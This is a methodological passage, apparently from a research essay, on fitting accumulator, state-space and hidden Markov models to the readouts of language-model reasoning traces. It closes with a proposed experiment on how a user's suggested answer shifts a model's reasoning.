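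Measured commitment times are less exact. If a researcher forces an answer every 40 tokens, commitment could have happened anywhere between two of those points, so the trace contributes the area under g(t) between them to the likelihood. A trace that reaches the token limit without a commitment contributes the probability that x has reached neither bound by then.

The definition of commitment causes a more serious problem, because the last change of preference is not the first time x reaches a bound. If x has the baseline drift and noise but no bounds, the favoured answer changes for the last time within the first 10 tokens in about 13% of long runs. With bounds, x reaches one that early in fewer than 1% of runs. Fitting the formula for g(t) to last-change times would therefore give wrong estimates, even if x followed the equation exactly. It is safer to simulate traces from the model, date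 their commitment by the same rule as in the real traces, and compare the two sets of times.

### Fitting the whole path

A state-space model avoids the need for a commitment time. One equation describes how the hidden evidence changes, and the other describes how the readout measures it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + v + βcₖ + γ(cₖ₊₁ − cₖ) + σεₖ

yₖ = xₖ + rηₖ

Here xₖ is the evidence at step k in log-odds, positive for 16:15 and negative for 16:05, and yₖ is the readout. The cue, c, is −1 while a suggestion of 16:05 is in the context, +1 while a suggestion of 16:15 is, and 0 otherwise. The parameter β is a biased drift that acts at every step. The parameter γ is a single shift when the cue enters, or a shift of the starting point if the cue is in the prompt. The random numbers ε and η are standard normal, σ scales the noise in the evidence, and r scales the readout error. Once x reaches b or −b, it stays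 there.

A forced answer gives the same probabilities every time for the same text, so "error" here means any part of the readout that doesn't carry over to the rest of the trace, such as the effect of an answer that the last sentence happened to name. With steps of 10 tokens, the baseline accumulator has σ² = 0.1. If r is 0.5, the changes between successive readouts have a variance of σ² + 2r² = 0.6, which is six times σ². Each error also affects two successive changes in opposite directions, giving them a correlation of −0.42. A researcher who took y for x would see a very noisy path that keeps returning to some level. Over 100 tokens, the variance from the evidence grows to 1, while the variance from the error stays at 0.5. This difference makes it possible to estimate both.

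If the model has no bounds, the Kalman filter gives the exact likelihood. It predicts each readout from the earlier ones, scores the prediction and updates its estimate of x. Suppose the estimate is 1.0, the readout is 2.0, and the estimate and the readout error each have a variance of 0.5. The new estimate is 1.5, halfway between the old estimate and the readout, and its variance falls to 0.25. With bounds, the distribution of x is no longer normal, so the researcher has to divide the range of x into small intervals and calculate numerically how probability moves between them.

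Neuroscientists have already fitted a model of this kind. DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, used 37,179 choices by 11 rats and recordings from 141 neurons. The task was the click comparison that Luo and colleagues also used. A single hidden total, a(t), changed according to

da = λa dt + Δ(t) dt + noise

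where Δ(t) is the difference between right and left clicks, and λ is negative for a leak and positive if early evidence grows in influence. Accumulation stopped at a bound. The same total determined both the firing rate of each neuron and the rat's choice, apart from a small share of random choices. DePasquale and colleagues estimated all parameters by maximum likelihood and checked that the method recovered known values from simulated data.

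Fitting the model to neural activity as well as choices gave a more certain estimate of a(t) than fitting it to choices alone. But a different accumulator fit each of the three brain regions, and none matched the one that best described the choices. One region gave more weight to early clicks, while another weighted early and late clicks almost equally. Since forced answers and probes from a reasoning model can also give different results, researchers should fit each readout separately before combining them.

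Even a joint fit may not date every decision. Luo and colleagues could identify a commitment time in only 34.7% of trials.

### Estimation by simulation

For many variants of the accumulator, the likelihood is hard to calculate but the model is easy to simulate. In simulation-based inference, a researcher draws parameters at random, simulates a data set from each draw, and trains a neural network to infer the parameters from the data. The trained network then gives a distribution of plausible parameters for the real data almost at once. *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that this approach was about as accurate for the drift-diffusion model as Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard and much slower method.

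A network trained on experiments with two conditions can't normally handle three. Wu and colleagues therefore split larger experiments into pairs of conditions and combined the results, which is valid because trials are independent in the model. Traces sampled separately from the same prompt are also independent, but successive readouts within a trace are not, so a split has to keep each trace whole.

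In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one network to fit more than 14 billion versions of three families of accumulation models. Its estimation error was 31–40% lower with 1,000 trials than with 200. Some parameters remained hard to estimate, including the variation in drift between trials. The network takes choices and response times as input, so fitting paths of readouts would need new simulations and a new network.

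### Rival models in the same notation

The readout equation can stay the same while the rule for x changes:

| Model | Rule for x | What carries over to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Single jump | x stays at its first level until a random step, then moves to the level of one answer for good | whether the jump has happened, and to which answer |
| Hidden Markov model | x = m_S, where the state S changes from i to j with probability Tᵢⱼ | the current state |
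| Return to a level | xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α(m − xₖ) + σεₖ | past changes, which fade |
| Regression on recent text | xₖ = w · fₖ + σεₖ, where fₖ lists features of the last sentence | nothing except the text itself |

A hidden Markov model could have three states, for undecided, favouring 16:15 and favouring 16:05. If it can never leave the last two, it describes a single jump from undecided to an answer. If it has dozens of states in a row and moves only between neighbours, it is almost indistinguishable from an accumulator, so researchers should fix the number of states in advance. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) is a partial precedent. It sorts reasoning steps into a few clusters and estimates the probability of moving from one to another. A typical sequence is describing the scenario, evaluating options and then giving the answer. These clusters describe the kind of step the reasoning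 model is writing, not which answer it favours.

The rule for returning to a level is a version of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) contrasts with ordinary diffusion. The spread of ordinary diffusion keeps growing, but the pull towards m makes the spread of this process level off. A leaky accumulator follows the same rule, because a drift v with a leak k is equivalent to a pull of strength k towards the level v/k. Support for this rival model would therefore count against lasting evidence and a fixed bound, but not against every form of accumulation.

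The regression on recent text is the most important rival model, because forced answers and probes may reflect only what the model is writing at that point. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a readout from Qwen3.5-4B identified the final answer 18% of the time 16 tokens before the model first named it in its conclusion. This rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after the mention. When Llama-3.1-8B was about to mention a different answer, the readout matched that answer 87% of the time and the final answer 24% of the time.

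Recent mentions of an answer do not explain every path. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the reasoning contained 29 statements naming a direction of movement as the answer before commitment and 1,751 after it. The preference must have been forming without such mentions, though it could still have followed other features of the text.

### A switching model of sentence-level activations

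The closest published relative of the proposed fit appears to be *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025). Carson and Reisizadeh recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 traces from eight models, none of them trained as reasoning models. They reduced the activations to 40 dimensions, which kept about half the variance, and fitted

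hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + V(M_S Vᵀhₖ + b_S) + noise

where h is the vector of activations, V translates between the 40 dimensions and the full vector, and S is one of four hidden regimes. Each regime has its own drift, set by M and b, and its own noise. On held-out traces, the model explained 68% of the variance in the next vector, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. In a separate comparison, removing the part of the drift that depends on the current activations cut the figure from 74% to 35%, so a constant drift within each regime would fit these activations badly.

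They also applied the model to about 3,000 traces in which Llama-2-70B or Gemma-7B met misinformation. After each sentence, they asked the language model a yes-or-no question about the false claim, a kind of forced answer. The probability of accepting the claim clustered near 0 and 1. A version with three regimes was 88% accurate for Llama and 85% accurate for Gemma at predicting whether the language model would finally accept the claim. In the terms used here, misinformation changed the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, making a move into the accepting regime much more likely.

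This model is drift-diffusion in the sense that the activations change by a drift plus noise, but it isn't a bounded decision model. No level of evidence ends the process, so the model has no decision time and cannot represent a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The 40 dimensions describe the content of the reasoning as well as any preference, and the main fit doesn't predict answers.

The evidence for regimes is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. Carson and Reisizadeh discarded small changes between sentences, which makes the paths look more abrupt. The main data contain only about four transitions per trace. Saturation could have produced some of the clustering near 0 and 1, because the belief score is a probability.

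### Parameters that trade off and models that mimic each other

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives a shortcut that illustrates the first problem.

With an unbiased start, the framework needs only the average choice, with choices coded as +1 or −1, and the average decision time. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives the drift divided by the distance to either bound. In the baseline accumulator, this ratio is 0.46/0.92 = 0.5, which matches its drift of 0.5 and distance of 1. A drift of 1 and a distance of 2 would give the same ratio, so the full distribution of times, or the path itself, is needed to tell the two cases apart.

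The standard error of the drift is s divided by the square root of the total time observed, so taking more readouts within the same time does not reduce it. With 100 baseline traces in each condition, the standard error of a difference in drift is about 0.14, which is small enough to detect a change from 0.5 to −0.09. A researcher would need about 1,700 traces per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 0.5 to 0.4.

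The standard safeguard is parameter recovery, which involves simulating the planned number of traces with known parameters, fitting the model to them, and checking whether the estimates match the known values. Even with this check, conclusions can still depend on the analyst. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, 17 teams tried to infer which aspect of people's behaviour an experiment had changed in each of 14 data sets. The teams mostly agreed, but their modelling choices affected some conclusions, and many simpler methods did as well as complex ones.

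A good fit also doesn't show that accumulation took place. Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov proved in 2014 that diffusion and ballistic accumulator models can match any pattern of choices and response times if nothing restricts how their parameters vary between trials. Much of what these models predict therefore comes from the assumed shape of that variation, such as a normal distribution.

Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, simulated a decider that doesn't add up evidence but discards each sample until one is strong enough to settle the choice, as a single sentence might for a reasoning model. An accumulator model fitted these data well. With 120 simulated trials, comparing the two models gave no strong support to either in 181 of 200 data sets. That number fell to 63 with 1,200 trials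 and to 1 with 12,000.

Stine and colleagues separated the models by requiring each to explain two tasks with the same strength of evidence. In one task, people answered when ready, and in the other, the display stopped at a random time. They also measured non-decision time separately. The model without accumulation then failed at least one test for all six participants, while the accumulator had clear support in three. The equivalent for a reasoning model is to estimate the parameters from traces that end on their own and use them to predict answers forced at random points. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* reports that later comparisons favoured accumulation in monkeys, humans and rats.

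Single jumps are hard to rule out even with recordings of the path. In a formal comparison, *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classified about half the trials as ramps and half as steps. Before collecting data, researchers should simulate traces from each candidate model, fit all the models to each set of traces, and count how often the model that generated them is selected.

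### A drift that changes during the trace

The drift is unlikely to stay constant throughout a trace. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, 68% of the sentences before commitment described the situation, compared with 29% afterwards. A user's remark halfway through would also change the drift at that point. Liu and colleagues show that replacing the changing drift with its average over the trace gives wrong results however much data there is.

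Suppose the drift is 1 for the first 50 tokens and 0 afterwards. A trace that reaches the bound at 100 tokens has an average drift of 0.5, and one that takes 500 tokens has an average of 0.1. The average thus depends on the decision time it is supposed to explain. Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 decision times from this process with a single bound at 1. The correct likelihood gave an estimate of 1.00, but the version using the average drift gave 2.61. In this example, the estimate from the averaged version is always above 2 in large samples, even if the true drift is negative.

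The error can also create a false difference between groups. In one simulated comparison, a test based on averaged drifts wrongly found an effect in 69 of 200 repetitions (34.5%), although its nominal error rate was 5%. The test with the correct likelihood produced no false positives. Researchers studying reasoning traces should therefore not represent a mid-trace remark by the share of the trace that follows it. The state-space model avoids the problem because c changes at the step where the remark appears.

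### Readout errors and differences between questions

Neighbouring readouts often follow the same sentence, so their errors are correlated. If five readouts in a row are too high because the text has just named 16:15, a model that assumes independent errors will fit this as real movement in x. Researchers can let each error depend on the previous one, take readouts only at the ends of sentences, and add a term for whether the latest sentence names an answer. If the prediction errors are still correlated after the fit, the model is missing something. Fresh continuations from the same prefix share part of their history, so the fit should not count them as independent traces.

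When a readout saturates at its upper limit, the log-odds could be any value at or above that limit, so the readout should contribute the probability of that whole range to the likelihood.

Differences between questions can look like an effect of pressure. Suppose easy questions have a drift of 1, hard ones have a drift of 0, and a cue has no effect. If 60% of the questions without a cue are easy but only 40% of those with one are, the average drift is 0.6 without the cue and 0.4 with it. Using the same questions in every condition prevents this, provided that any later filtering removes the same questions from each. Sorting traces by their final answer would reintroduce the apparent drift caused by selection.

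The effect of the cue will also differ between questions, so the model should give each question its own starting point, drift and response to the cue. If the effect on drift has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, sampling more traces from ten questions cannot reduce the standard error of the average effect below about 0.16. With a hundred questions, that limit falls to 0.05. Held-out tests should leave out whole questions, because otherwise a flexible model can predict well by fitting the quirks of individual questions.

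### Whether one number is enough

An accumulator assumes that x contains everything from the past that matters for the next step. Zhang and colleagues call their readout δ an exact scalar summary of the model's present preference between two answers, which does not imply that δ is enough to predict the next preference. Similarly, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* defines an expected change in the current answer that may depend on the whole text, so finding such a change is not evidence for an accumulator.

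The decisive check compares two predictions of the next readout on held-out questions. The first should use the Kalman filter's estimate of the present x, the question's drift and the cue. The second should add features of the earlier text, such as whether it contains an uncorrected slip or has mentioned the user's opinion. If these features improve the prediction, the single number x does not capture everything relevant in the earlier text. Using only the present readout in the first prediction would be unfair to the accumulator, because earlier readouts help to estimate x when the readout contains error, even if x is all that matters. They also reveal whether the question has a high or low drift.

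Sampling fresh continuations is a more direct test. A researcher can find two prefixes for the same question with equal log-odds, only one of which contains an uncorrected slip, and sample 100 continuations from each. If 70% of the continuations from the prefix with the slip end in 16:15, compared with 50% from the other, the difference is about three standard errors, which is good evidence against the accumulator. Averaging the readouts over several forcing texts would make it less likely that the prefixes match only by chance.

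There is already reason to expect a one-dimensional model to fail. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that inserting a wrong answer reversed most forced answers but hardly changed where the reasoning ended up. In brain recordings, too, Luo and colleagues found that a two-dimensional model fitted better than a one-dimensional one in 21 of the 27 sessions they compared. For reasoning models, a second dimension could separate the answer that the latest text suggests from a slower-changing preference that guides the rest of the trace.

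### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. It uses 100 multiple-choice questions that an open reasoning model answers correctly in 30–90% of pilot traces, with most errors going to one wrong option. This keeps the choice close to two answers and leaves room for a cue to help or harm. Each question appears in four conditions:

- **No cue:** the prompt contains neutral text of the same length as the cue.
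- **Cue without a speaker:** the prompt contains "The answer is 16:05".
- **User's cue:** the prompt attributes the same answer to the user.
- **Mid-trace cue:** the model starts with the neutral text. At a fixed token, the researcher replaces that text with the user's cue and lets the model continue from its own reasoning.

The cue is right in half the traces and wrong in the rest, and the option letters change between traces. The researcher inserts the mid-trace cue at the token matching the pilot's median commitment time, so that some traces have a clear leading option at that point and others do not. The researcher should not choose the position based on the preference in each trace.

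With 20 traces for each combination of question, condition and cue direction, the experiment needs 14,000 traces. If traces average 1,000 tokens and the researcher forces an answer every 20 tokens, the experiment also needs 700,000 short readouts. If the standard deviation between questions is 0.5 on the scale of the baseline accumulator, the design would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in drift of about 0.17 on that scale.

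In the table, the gap is the difference between the average readouts with and without the cue, before traces reach a bound:

| Model | Cue in the prompt | Cue mid-trace, still undecided | Cue mid-trace, one answer far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator, cue shifts the evidence once | constant gap from the first readout | immediate gap that stays constant | no effect after the bound |
| Accumulator, cue biases the drift | gap grows from zero | gap grows from the cue onwards | no effect after the bound |
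| Accumulator, cue brings one bound nearer | same path, earlier commitment to the suggestion | traces already past the new bound commit at once | no effect after the bound |
| Single jump | more jumps to the suggestion | more jumps to the suggestion from then on | no effect after the jump |
| Hidden Markov model with three states | more moves to the suggestion | more moves to the suggestion from then on | the model can still switch |
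| Return to a level, cue changes the level | gap grows, then levels off | gap grows, then levels off | as large an effect as when undecided |
| Regression on recent text | gap where the text echoes the suggestion | brief gaps after each echo | brief gaps after each echo |

The same predictions apply when the cue has no speaker. The user's own influence is the difference between the parameters fitted in that condition and those fitted when the user gives the cue.

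The researcher would fit every model to 80 questions in the first three conditions, then predict the mid-trace condition without changing any parameters. The other 20 questions test whether the results carry over to new material. Each model's score is the average log probability density it assigns to new readouts. A lead of 0.02 per readout makes a trace of 50 readouts 2.7 times as probable under the better model. If the regression on recent text scores as well as the accumulator, the readouts provide no reason to assume that evidence accumulates. If the accumulator scores better, the researcher can sample fresh continuations from the mid-trace point to test whether its x also predicts the final answers.
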